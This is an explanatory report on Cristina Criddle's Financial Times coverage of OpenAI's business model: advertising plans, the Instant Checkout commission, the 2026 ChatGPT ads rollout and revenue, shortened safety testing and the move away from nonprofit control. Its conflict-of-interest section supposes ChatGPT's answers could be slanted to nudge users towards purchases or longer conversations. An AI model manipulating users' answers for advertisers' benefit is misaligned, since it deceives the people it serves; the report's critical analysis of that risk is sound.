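# Cristina Criddle's reporting on OpenAI's business model and advertising plans

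## What did OpenAI's finance chief tell the Financial Times about advertising in December 2024?

Cristina Criddle covers artificial intelligence for the Financial Times (FT) from San Francisco. According to two speaker biographies, INBOUND's *Cristina Criddle* and Speakers Associates' *Cristina Criddle*, she reported on technology for the BBC on television, radio and podcasts, produced the 2022 documentary *The Instagram Effect*, and spent three years in London as the FT's technology correspondent. In 2022, staff at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, used her personal TikTok account to access her location data to try to identify her sources. ByteDance later admitted this.

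On 2 December 2024 the FT published an interview with Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. Friar said that OpenAI was considering advertising. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, carried no ads at the time. The outlets that relayed the interview credited the FT without naming a reporter, so Criddle's involvement is unconfirmed. The rest of this section relies on those outlets' quotations and summaries, not on the FT article itself.

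### What OpenAI earned and spent

Sam Altman, the chief executive, co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), was to build general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI and international law, cites OpenAI's March 2019 announcement of a commercial arm, OpenAI LP. The nonprofit controlled this capped-profit subsidiary, which could take investors' money and pay them a limited return.

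That arrangement was still in place when Friar spoke to the FT, though OpenAI was trying to leave it and restructured in 2025. Investors had put in $6.6bn in October 2024, reportedly on condition that OpenAI became a for-profit company within two years, according to MediaCat's *OpenAI and the allure of advertising*. Elon Musk, an early donor, had just asked a court to stop the change, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says ads aren't coming soon*, which also covered the advertising interview.

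OpenAI's income came from individuals who paid $20 a month for the premium version of ChatGPT, companies that bought subscriptions for their staff, and developers who paid to run its models inside their own products through its API. Margins on the API were thin, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI explores advertising model amid revenue expansion efforts* (2024).

Most people who used ChatGPT paid nothing, though each question they typed cost OpenAI money. Willison (2024), quoting a New York Times report on company documents, says that about 350 million people used OpenAI's services each month as of June and that roughly 10 million, about one in thirty-five, paid the monthly fee. At $20 a month, those subscribers would bring in $2.4bn a year, well over half of the revenue OpenAI expected for 2024.

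MediaCat reported that OpenAI projected a $5bn loss on revenue of $3.7bn for 2024. ITPro reported revenue of $3.6bn and costs that could pass $8.5bn, which implies nearly the same loss. Alongside its interview, the FT reported revenue of about $4bn and a cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds the money coming in, of more than $5bn. The $4bn is an annualised run rate, which scales revenue from a recent short period up to twelve months, so in a company growing this fast it will be higher than revenue for the calendar year.

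EMARKETER's *OpenAI is preparing to launch ads—maybe* and Tech.co's *Are Ads Coming to ChatGPT?* both misreported the second number, $5bn, as the amount OpenAI was spending. With $4bn of revenue, that would mean a shortfall of only about $1bn, making the company's finances look much healthier than they were.

Reports also disagree about OpenAI's valuation. Business Today and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Weighing the Addition of Ads to AI Products* give $150bn, while EMARKETER and Futurism give $157bn. The October funding round very probably explains the difference, since adding the $6.6bn raised to $150bn gives $156.6bn, or about $157bn. The lower figure would then be the valuation before the new investment, and the higher one the valuation after it. If so, PYMNTS made a minor error in giving $150bn as the valuation after the round.

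### The target of one billion users

The FT had already spoken to Friar for a story that it ran two days earlier, on 30 November 2024. It reported that OpenAI was aiming for one billion users over the next year. ChatGPT was two years old that day and had 250 million weekly active users, meaning people who use it at least once in a given week. GZERO Media's *Can OpenAI reach 1 billion users?* noted that the target meant quadrupling that number. (The count was moving quickly in any case. Within days Altman put it above 300 million, according to MediaCat.)

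The company expected to gain new users through its own search engine, the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's products, and AI agents, which carry out tasks for people instead of only chatting with them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hopes Apple Partnership Can Mark 1 Billion Users* also reports a plan by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, to build clusters of data centres across the American Midwest and Southwest. Friar said the company had added $10bn of liquidity to its balance sheet since she joined in June and would raise more, as both equity and debt. She said it needed to keep its models at the frontier, and "that is expensive".

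PYMNTS's summary of this story does not mention advertising, but GZERO Media connected the two, listing advertising among the ways OpenAI might secure its finances. The connection is sensible because most of the 750 million new users would be on the free version unless people became much more willing to pay, and consumer internet companies have usually used advertising to earn money from people who do not pay.

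### The interview and the follow-up statement

Friar told the FT that OpenAI wanted to be "thoughtful about when and where we implement" ads, a remark that nearly every outlet repeated on 2 and 3 December. Business Today also included a less widely quoted but more informative remark, in which Friar said "I don't preclude [ads]" but added that for now there was "lots of low-hanging fruit in the way we are doing things." In other words, OpenAI could still earn more from the products it already sold, and Friar meant to start there. ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month subscription that the company began selling that same week, seems to be an example of this approach.

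Friar also named two drawbacks of advertising. Revenue rises and falls with the economy, since companies cut their marketing budgets in bad years. A company that has to please advertisers may also pay less attention to its users, a conflict of interest that critics later emphasised much more strongly. It would be odd for a finance chief to volunteer these drawbacks if an advertising product were nearly ready, which makes her later statement slightly more credible.

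Besides the interview, the FT drew on people familiar with the matter and its own analysis of LinkedIn accounts to report that OpenAI had been hiring advertising specialists from Meta and Google. They included Shivakumar Venkataraman, who had led search advertising at Google and joined OpenAI as a vice president. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, had overseen ad-supported products at Instagram and at Twitter, now X. Friar pointed to his Instagram background, saying he "knows how this [introducing ads] works". People with knowledge of the discussions also told the FT that OpenAI's executives were divided over how to introduce advertising, and that Altman was warming to the idea.

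ITPro reported that OpenAI told journalists it was a coincidence that some of its recruits had a background in advertising. That is easier to believe of Weil than of Venkataraman. Almost anybody who has run a large consumer app at Instagram or Twitter has worked with advertising, because advertising paid for those apps, and OpenAI would have wanted such a person whatever its plans were. Venkataraman's speciality was narrower, but OpenAI was also building a search engine, and a senior engineer or manager from Google's search business would be useful for that too. The hires show that OpenAI had the people it would need for an advertising business, but not that it had decided to build one.

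After the interview, Friar sent the FT a statement saying that OpenAI's business was growing rapidly and that the company saw significant opportunities in its existing model. She wrote that it was "open to exploring other revenue streams in the future" but had "no active plans to pursue advertising".

Nothing in the statement seems to contradict the interview, though many readers took it as a retreat. Companies often consider things without planning them. In the interview, Friar described advertising as a possibility that OpenAI would approach with care, and left open whether ads would come at all, in which product, and in what form. In the statement, she described the company's plans at the time. The word "active" narrows the denial further, because executives could keep arguing about advertising, and specialists could keep joining, without anybody having an active plan. Friar also promised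 nothing about the following year, so both the remark and the statement would have been true when she made them even if OpenAI had adopted a plan in January 2025. The company announced ads in January 2026 for the free version of ChatGPT and for Go, its cheapest subscription, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Tech.co read the interview more strongly, reporting that Friar had said the question was no longer whether users would see ads, only "when and where". Her wording gives this some support, since people who promise to be thoughtful about when they do something generally intend to do it. But the quotation is only part of a sentence, and in the same interview Friar said that she did not preclude ads, which would be a strange way to describe a settled decision. Tech.co quotes that remark too, but it also presents a sentence of the FT's own narration as Friar's statement, so its account of her words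 should be treated with some care. ITPro paraphrased OpenAI's position as being that advertising was "an if, not a when".

### Altman's "last resort"

Friar's remarks drew attention partly because Altman had criticised advertising so harshly. During a visit to Harvard for events hosted by the venture capital fund Xfund, which HKS Student Review dates to 1 May 2024, he called ads a "last resort" for OpenAI and said that "ads-plus-AI is sort of uniquely unsettling to me". *For whose sake*, an essay reprinted by DT Next, gives his reason, which is that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service". The second drawback Friar named is a milder version of this complaint.

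Altman's Harvard talk took place seven months before the finance chief's comments, but some of the December coverage made it sound more recent. MediaCat placed it "last month", and Abdullahi (2024), in *OpenAI’s CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It ‘Last Resort’*, called it recent and put the two executives side by side in the headline. Readers of either would think the two had contradicted each other within a few weeks. By December, the FT's sources were saying that Altman had softened his position.

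Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* (2025), a timeline of OpenAI's approach to advertising, lists the interview under the heading "OpenAI reverses anti-advertising stance" and describes Friar as making a "180 shift". That label is puzzling, since the only words of Friar's that the timeline quotes are "no active plans to pursue advertising".

Altman had never said that OpenAI would refuse advertising, so considering it was not a reversal. He had called ads a last resort, and at Harvard he said he was not claiming that OpenAI would "never consider ads". In another 2024 interview, which Search Engine Land's *OpenAI has no immediate plans for ChatGPT advertising* quotes at length, he said that he hated ads "as an aesthetic choice" and liked having customers who knew that no advertiser had influenced their answers. But he was also sure that there was "an ad unit that makes sense for LLMs" (large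 language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT).

Before early 2024, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, Altman said that he "wouldn't say never" to advertising, as B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads* reported. He added that it might be a plausible solution for customers who had no other way to access OpenAI's services. The company made a very similar case in 2026.

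Friar's position in December 2024 is consistent with Altman's view of advertising as a last resort. If there was still low-hanging fruit, OpenAI had not yet reached that point. Its finances also suggest that it had not. The company was burning cash at an alarming rate, somewhat over $5bn a year, but its $10bn of liquidity would last almost two years at that rate. The burn was likely to grow, but investors were still willing to put in more.

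Digiday is right that something had changed. In May, Altman told a Harvard audience how much he disliked ads. In December, Friar calmly discussed with the FT who at the company knew how to introduce them, and the FT's sources said Altman was coming round to the idea. Digiday attributes the change to the cost of the technology, which is plausible, although the December coverage doesn't quote Friar or Altman giving that reason. It would be fairer to call it a change in tone and readiness, since OpenAI's stated policy in both months was that it preferred other income but did not rule out ads.

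### How other outlets presented the story

Several outlets played the story down. Search Engine Land, a search marketing publication, told readers not to expect ads in ChatGPT anytime soon, and ITPro's headline said they were not coming soon, "if ever". An OpenAI representative told Axios that the company had no current plans to introduce advertising (*OpenAI looks at chatbot ads*, 2024). EMARKETER put "maybe" in its headline and suggested Friar had "accidentally overshared" with the FT.

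That last idea is a guess, and there is some evidence against it. Friar gave her statement to the FT, and Business Today reported the interview and the statement together early on 3 December, Indian time. The FT had therefore probably printed both in the same story. OpenAI seems more likely to have qualified Friar's remarks before publication than to have done damage control afterwards.

Others assumed advertising was coming and asked how it would affect the product. Axios called the news "hardly surprising" but still a wake-up call. It argued that the format of the ads mattered. An ad that is clearly labeled and separate from the answer is much like the ads people already see beside search results, and Microsoft and a startup called Adzedek were already supplying such ads to the makers of custom chatbots. But if the line between ad and answer blurs, users can no longer tell whose interests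 the chatbot is serving. Futurism was openly hostile. It said OpenAI would be crossing "a Rubicon of sleaziness" if it put ads in ChatGPT, and imagined someone asking for the best air fryer and getting the one whose maker had paid.

MediaCat questioned whether OpenAI could sell advertising at all. It quoted Ed Zitron, a technology writer, who said the company would need a way to target ads and a team to sell them, or would have to give a good part of the revenue to an outside ad network. By MediaCat's account, OpenAI had no infrastructure to serve, track or sell ads in December 2024. This is perhaps the best reason to believe Friar's statement, since a company with an active plan would have had to start building that infrastructure.

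## Did OpenAI go on to earn money from people who do not pay for ChatGPT?

OpenAI did earn money from these users, though less than it told investors to expect. It first tried taking a commission when people bought things inside ChatGPT, a plan that Criddle and two colleagues reported before the company announced it. OpenAI largely gave up on commissions within six months. It then sold advertising, which grew quickly and by December 2026 made up about 6% of the company's annualised revenue.

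### The checkout

On 16 July 2025 the FT reported that OpenAI was building a checkout into ChatGPT and would take a commission from merchants on the sales. TipRanks names the reporters as Cristina Criddle, Hannah Murphy and Daniel Thomas. ChatGPT already showed products, but users had to follow a link to a retailer's website to buy them. Under the new plan, they would pay inside the chat and the merchant would fulfil the order.

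The Financial Times story relied on multiple people familiar with the proposals, according to Reuters' *OpenAI working on payment checkout system within ChatGPT, FT reports* (2025). Gandhi (2025) writes in *OpenAI plans to take a share of ChatGPT's shopping sales* that OpenAI and partners such as Shopify, which supplies checkout technology to online shops, had been showing early versions to brands and discussing terms, and that the details could still change. Gandhi also explains that the plan was appealing because OpenAI had so far earned nothing from users of the free version.

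A commission also suited Altman, who had called ads a last resort the year before. He said OpenAI was exploring a 2% affiliate commission on purchases made after using ChatGPT's product discovery tools, according to *OpenAI Moves into E-Commerce with Commission-Based Model for ChatGPT Sales* (Calviño, 2025). This avoids part of what he disliked about advertising, because the merchant pays only after a sale and doesn't pay for placement. But OpenAI would still earn more when people bought more, so the commission was a step towards advertising.

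Some founders of small retail companies worried that the checkout would become "pay to play", according to Modern Retail's *‘It fundamentally changes what it means to be an e-commerce brand’* (2025).

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025, less than eleven weeks after the FT's story, and it worked much as the reporters had described. Americans using the free version or two of the paid ones could buy single items from Etsy sellers, and OpenAI promised that over a million Shopify merchants would follow. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, called Instant Checkout a big step towards earning money from 700 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing.

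OpenAI's announcement, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), promised that product results were unsponsored and that the merchant's fee did not influence them. A few lines later, it listed "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" among the factors ChatGPT considers when several merchants sell the same product. OpenAI said this improves the user's experience, which is reasonable, since buying inside the chat takes fewer steps. But although the fee didn't change which product ChatGPT recommended, a shop that had agreed to pay it could rank above one that hadn't.

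Very few merchants joined. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told investors that only about a dozen of the company's millions of merchants were selling through AI tools, and he blamed the AI companies for the delay. OpenAI had to connect each retailer by hand, and as of February 2026 it had no system for collecting state sales taxes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* reports these details, citing The Information.

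More merchants might not have saved the checkout. Walmart sold through it, and according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026), Walmart executive Daniel Danker said the share of shoppers who went on to buy was three times lower when the purchase was completed inside ChatGPT than when shoppers were sent to Walmart's website. Walmart is only one retailer, and it had its own ChatGPT app to promote. But the comparison is between two routes to the same shop, so it is better evidence than a low sales total would be. Several people involved also told Modern Retail (2026) that the program didn't drive sales.

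OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout on 24 March 2026. *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the feature had been less flexible than OpenAI wanted, and that merchants could use their own checkouts while the company concentrated on helping people find products. This understates the problem, since few merchants offered Instant Checkout and few shoppers used it. Retailers can still build apps inside ChatGPT, but The Decoder pointed out that some or all of the commission OpenAI had counted on would now go to its partners. The Decoder also reported that only about 5% of users paid for ChatGPT.

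### Ads in ChatGPT

In early December 2025, Altman declared a "red alert" over growing competition, and OpenAI planned to postpone side projects, including its work on ads, according to heise online's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue*. But on 16 January 2026, the company announced that it would test ads. Fortune noted that Google had insisted two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in Gemini, its rival chatbot.

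Heise suggests that OpenAI's losses explain the change of mind. So does *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), a critical article from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights that cites internal projections of a $14bn loss by the end of 2026. This explanation is probably right, although neither source had direct evidence of what the executives were thinking.

OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February with logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go tiers. The more expensive subscriptions carry no ads. Free users can refuse ads, but they then get fewer messages a day.

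OpenAI set out its rules for ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads are labelled, appear at the bottom of an answer and do not influence it. The company does not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers, and users can turn off personalisation. It also promised not to optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. During the test, it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whose age its systems predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics.

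The promise about data limits what advertisers receive, but not what OpenAI uses to choose ads. According to its launch notice, *Reklaamide testimine ChatGPT‑s* (2026) (Estonian for "Testing ads in ChatGPT"), advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, while OpenAI uses the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to ads. Someone who asks about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. The January announcement had mentioned only the current conversation as the basis for choosing ads, though the offer to turn off personalisation suggested that OpenAI might use more.

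OpenAI has also changed how it chooses between advertisers, or at least how it describes the choice. In February it said it would show the most relevant ad first. By October it was describing a system in which a custom language model works out what the user wants over several turns and runs auctions for the ad space, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). The auctions take into account what advertisers bid, though relevance can still count.

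OpenAI extended the pilot to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the spring, then announced five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan. In May it opened Ads Manager, a tool that lets businesses buy ads without a salesperson or an agency. By the end of August it was selling ads in more than 40 countries.

### What the ads earn

OpenAI forecast $2.5bn of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100bn in 2030, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*.

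OpenAI's advertising business has grown very fast. Less than two months after launch, it passed an annualised run rate of $100m, with more than 600 advertisers, according to a CNBC report cited in Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*. On 31 August, OpenAI announced a run rate of $1bn and "tens of thousands" of advertisers in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December, Friar told an industry event that the run rate had been $2bn before the holiday season and $3bn after Cyber Monday, 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last two figures come from a short article in a small outlet, so they are less secure than the August figure, which OpenAI published itself.

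A run rate of $3bn means that ads were bringing in about $250m a month, or $8m a day, not that OpenAI earned $3bn from ads in 2026. Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the pace may well have dropped afterwards.

The rough full-year estimate below is the author's own, based on the successive run rates. It assumes that the run rate reached $100m in late March and $2bn in mid-November, rose in a straight line between the known points, and stays at $3bn through December.

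| Period in 2026 | Annualised run rate | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February to late March | $0 to $100m | $6m |
| Late March to 31 August | $100m to $1bn | $238m |
| 31 August to mid-November | $1bn to $2bn | $313m |
| Mid-November to 30 November | $2bn to $3bn | $104m |
| December | $3bn | $250m |
| **Total** | | **about $910m** |

This total is probably high. If growth compounded instead of following a straight line, more of it came late in each period. If the Cyber Monday spike also faded at once, December would bring in closer to $170m and the total would be about $725m. Either way, OpenAI would earn roughly a third of the $2.5bn it forecast. To reach the forecast from the table's total at the end of November, it would need more than $1.8bn in December, over seven times what a $3bn run rate brings in per month.

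EMARKETER's August headline that the $1bn run rate put the 2026 target "within closer reach" was therefore generous. It implicitly compares a run rate with a year's revenue. On that basis, a reader could easily mistake the $3bn run rate for evidence that OpenAI had beaten its $2.5bn target. The 2030 forecast is 33 times even the Cyber Monday pace.

A few days before the August announcement, people at advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads were not performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI has answered such doubts with some successes, including an online shop whose sales from ads over 28 days were three times what it spent on them. But OpenAI picked the example, and a shop with that return could still lose money. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it makes only 90 cents for every dollar it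 spends on ads.

Revenue can grow quickly even if many advertisers are disappointed, because new ones keep trying ChatGPT ads. Between March and August, the run rate rose tenfold while the number of advertisers rose more than thirtyfold (taking "tens of thousands" to mean at least 20,000). The average advertiser was spending much less in August than in March, partly because small businesses had joined through Ads Manager. Knowing how many of the early advertisers came back would be more informative.

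### Ads and OpenAI's finances

OpenAI has grown substantially since Friar's 2024 interview. Its annualised revenue run rate was $5.5bn in December 2024 and $10bn in June 2025, according to the Deccan Herald. In a January 2026 post titled *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar put the run rate at more than $20bn for 2025. ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* quotes her figures correctly but also describes the $20bn as revenue for 2025. Actual revenue that year was $13.1bn, according to CNBC's sources, cited by The Daily Upside.

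OpenAI's revenue then grew for most of 2026 and stalled in the autumn. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put annualized revenue at $50bn, well below the figure in earlier reports. It was still about $50bn at the end of November, some 20% below the company's expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI has projected revenue of about $35bn for the full year, EconoTimes reported. Ads would supply 2% to 3% of that on the estimate above.

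The company's spending has grown too. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in cash in 2026, about nine times the 2024 level. Its operating loss in the last quarter was $13.5bn, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130bn on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at the rate expected for 2026. But it was struggling to complete a $20bn funding round and plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, so it has strong reasons to show investors that a new line of business is growing. A spokesperson told Forlini that advertising was "scaling rapidly".

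### The conflict of interest

The main objection to ads in a chatbot is about the incentives they create. By August 2026 most campaigns on ChatGPT used bids for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, so OpenAI earns more when people see more ads, click on them and buy. OpenAI also controls the answer above the ad and has a good deal of influence over how long the conversation lasts. It could therefore raise its revenue by nudging people towards buying something, or by keeping them talking so that it can show more ads.

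Users often want something different from what OpenAI and its advertisers want. If someone asks whether to replace a slow five-year-old laptop, the best advice may be to delete some programs and keep it, but then nobody makes a sale. A slightly more positive answer about new laptops would be worth more to OpenAI and the advertiser, and the user would have trouble noticing the difference.

This could happen without anyone at OpenAI intending it, if staff test many small changes to ChatGPT and keep the ones that raise revenue. Ads can also bring in enough money from a longer free conversation to cover its cost. Without ads, each extra message only adds to OpenAI's costs, so the company saves money when a free user gets a good answer and leaves.

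OpenAI therefore has a temptation to corrupt ChatGPT's answers to sell more laptops, but that doesn't show it has done so, and it also has a serious reason not to. Even at the Cyber Monday peak, ads were only about 6% of the run rate, and the rest depends largely on people and companies trusting ChatGPT enough to pay for it. For now, corrupting the answers would not be worth the risk to that trust, but it would become more tempting if advertising grew to anything like $100bn.

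OpenAI's first reply is that it keeps answers separate from ads. Anyone with a free account can check the visible part of this by looking at where ads appear, whether they are labeled, and whether they appear beside questions about health. Researchers could also submit the same questions many times from free and paid accounts and compare how often the answers recommend an advertiser's products. This would detect changes made only to the answers of people who see ads, but not a commercial slant in the underlying model, because paying users would get it too.

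OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent is harder to test from outside. Researchers could measure whether conversations get longer, but that might mean ChatGPT had become more useful. To know whether OpenAI had kept the promise, they would need to see its internal targets and experiments. Users also can't see everything OpenAI does with their past chats, although advertisers can confirm what data they receive.

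The company also reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. This is weak evidence, because the pilot was under seven weeks old and OpenAI chose the measures itself. By August it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong", which is vaguer and could be true even after a small decline.

OpenAI's broadest defence is that ads let more people use good AI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reported that Friar told Davos in January 2026 that the company's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". The argument has considerable merit, since more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, most of them without paying, and many could not easily afford $20 a month. Outsiders can check whether the free version improves and its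 limits loosen, but not easily whether ads are the reason. OpenAI had already launched the cheap Go subscription in 171 countries before it showed any ads. Ad revenue is also too small at present to support the argument much, since a year of it, on the estimate above, would cover about a week of OpenAI's cash burn.

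## What did Criddle report about commercial pressure and the move away from nonprofit control?

In June 2025, Criddle and three colleagues reported that Microsoft was prepared to walk away from talks that OpenAI had to complete to become a more conventional company. In April 2025 the FT ran a story on shorter safety tests, and in February 2026 it ran one on departing senior staff. Outlets that relayed or reprinted these two stories credited the FT without naming a reporter, so Criddle's involvement is unconfirmed.

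Criddle's stories contain good evidence that commercial pressure affects OpenAI's decisions, but much less about whether its models are more dangerous as a result. Critics often use reporting like this to argue that commercial pressure has made OpenAI less safe. Their argument depends on showing that OpenAI needs revenue, that this need changes its decisions, and that those changes reduce safety. Hardly anyone would dispute the need for revenue, since the company expects to burn $45bn in 2026.

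### Less time for safety testing

On 11 April 2025 the FT reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing, which checks models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Staff and outside groups had recently been getting just days to test new models, while testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had up to six months.

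Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes an FT source who knew about the testing of o3, a model then close to release: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." A source also said that GPT-4's testers had found dangerous capabilities two months into their work. This is the most worrying detail, because a test lasting a few days might have missed those capabilities.

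A more specific complaint concerned fine-tuning, which means giving a model extra training on specialised material. This training could make a model useful to someone making a biological weapon, even if it wasn't before, so OpenAI had committed to testing for this. The FT reported that OpenAI had done these tests only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI's safety report for a newer model, o3-mini, gave a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. Readers can check the report without relying on unnamed sources, though OpenAI might have run tests it didn't publish.

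A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI was testing "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development. The company answered that these were nearly identical to the final models. In a later account of its external testing, OpenAI said it gives outside testers early checkpoints. Early access gives testers more time, but the more OpenAI changes a model afterwards, the less their results apply to the version people use.

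Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating tests. This fairly answers the comparison with GPT-4, since a test that can run overnight doesn't need months. It answers the criticism about fine-tuning less well, because fine-tuning still takes special datasets, more training and outside experts. OpenAI responded to that criticism by saying that nobody requires fine-tuning.

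METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, then supported part of the story under its own name. It said it had "relatively little time" with o3 and less than it had with an earlier model, o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

Together these accounts make it very likely that OpenAI gave testers less time with o3. The FT's sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI, which is plausible. But competing with rivals isn't quite the same as needing revenue, and a lab funded by donations might also rush to be first. Shorter tests probably made OpenAI more likely to miss dangers, but the coverage doesn't describe any that it missed.

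In August 2026 the FT reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

OpenAI has since given some outsiders closer access. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards in a secure environment on its premises. This would meet part of the 2025 complaint if the assessors get enough time. In July the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute gave OpenAI a C, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+.

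### The plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning its capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would own shares in the company and use the proceeds for charitable work, but would no longer control the company.

OpenAI argued that its mission required more money than donations could provide. Donors had given it about $137m in cash in its early years, while its October 2024 funding round raised 48 times as much. Investors putting in such sums wanted ordinary shares. OpenAI was surely right about the scale of its needs, since even the Gates Foundation's $86bn would last less than two years at the rate OpenAI expects to burn cash in 2026.

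But a need for investors doesn't show that the nonprofit had to give up control, and the strongest objections were to that loss of control. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would leave the company free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Spending on good causes would do little for the original mission if other people made the decisions about pricing and safety.

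The new legal form would not fix this. The News International explained that a public benefit corporation's board only has to "balance" its mission against profit. The board can therefore still put profit first in a particular decision.

Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI, alleging that it had broken its agreements with him by putting profit ahead of the public good. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself backed for-profit status, and had left after failing to get majority ownership and full control. OpenAI's reply, if right, damages Musk's standing as a critic but does not address Brundage's criticism.

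In April 2025 Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit. In *An Open Letter*, the coalition asked why safeguards that Altman told Congress in 2023 were important had become obstacles in 2024. OpenAI could answer that its costs had risen enormously, which would be a good reason to let investors earn more but not obviously a reason to change who was in charge.

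On 5 May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI went ahead with the public benefit corporation.

### Microsoft and the final deal

OpenAI still needed the consent of Microsoft, its largest backer. On 18 June 2025, Criddle, Kinder, Rafe Uddin and George Hammond reported in *Microsoft prepared to walk away from high-stakes OpenAI talks* that Microsoft had considered halting the negotiations if the two companies could not agree on critical issues. Their unnamed sources were people with knowledge of Microsoft's plans, people close to each company and two former Microsoft executives. The article did not give the total number of sources.

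The main dispute was over how much of the restructured company Microsoft should get for the more than $13bn it had invested. Proposals ranged from 20% to 49%. Microsoft's existing contract gave it exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models, a 20% share of OpenAI's revenue up to $92bn, and access to OpenAI's technology until 2030. If the talks failed, Microsoft could keep that contract.

OpenAI had much more to lose from delay. Investors in its last two funding rounds had agreed that their shares would turn into debt if the company failed to become a for-profit. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could cut its $30bn investment by $10bn if OpenAI missed a year-end deadline.

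The companies replied in a joint statement that talks were continuing and that they were optimistic. The FT's sources also said Microsoft was acting in good faith and that the two sides were meeting daily, so the situation was calmer than the headline suggests.

Some of these sources had an obvious interest in the story. A company seeking better terms benefits when the other side reads that it might leave, and one person close to OpenAI thought Microsoft was "just making OpenAI sweat". The threat could still have been real, since Microsoft liked the contract it had. The deal the two companies reached four months later doesn't disprove it, because a believable threat to leave can help bring about a deal.

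The investors' conditions matter more for the argument about commercial pressure because they clearly show the need for money affecting a decision about how to govern the company. With $10bn at stake, OpenAI had a very large financial reason to finish restructuring in 2025, whatever its directors thought about the timing.

The deal closed on 28 October 2025. Microsoft got about 27% of the company, worth around $135bn, and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, but lost its exclusive cloud rights, according to Fortune (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got 26% and a warrant for more shares if the company's valuation reaches a set level. ICT Business reported in *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities* that investors and current and former employees hold the remaining 47%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's stake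 at about $130bn. Both valuations imply that the company is worth about $500bn.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial arm | Capped-profit subsidiary | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation |
| Who controls it | The nonprofit | Its own board | The nonprofit |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |

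The Foundation controls the company with only a 26% stake because it can appoint and remove the directors, and its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have been entirely separate, with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain. The critics therefore won significant concessions. OpenAI has also built a balance sheet of $130bn with the nonprofit in charge, which suggests it could raise the money without ending nonprofit control, though it may well have needed to remove the cap on returns.

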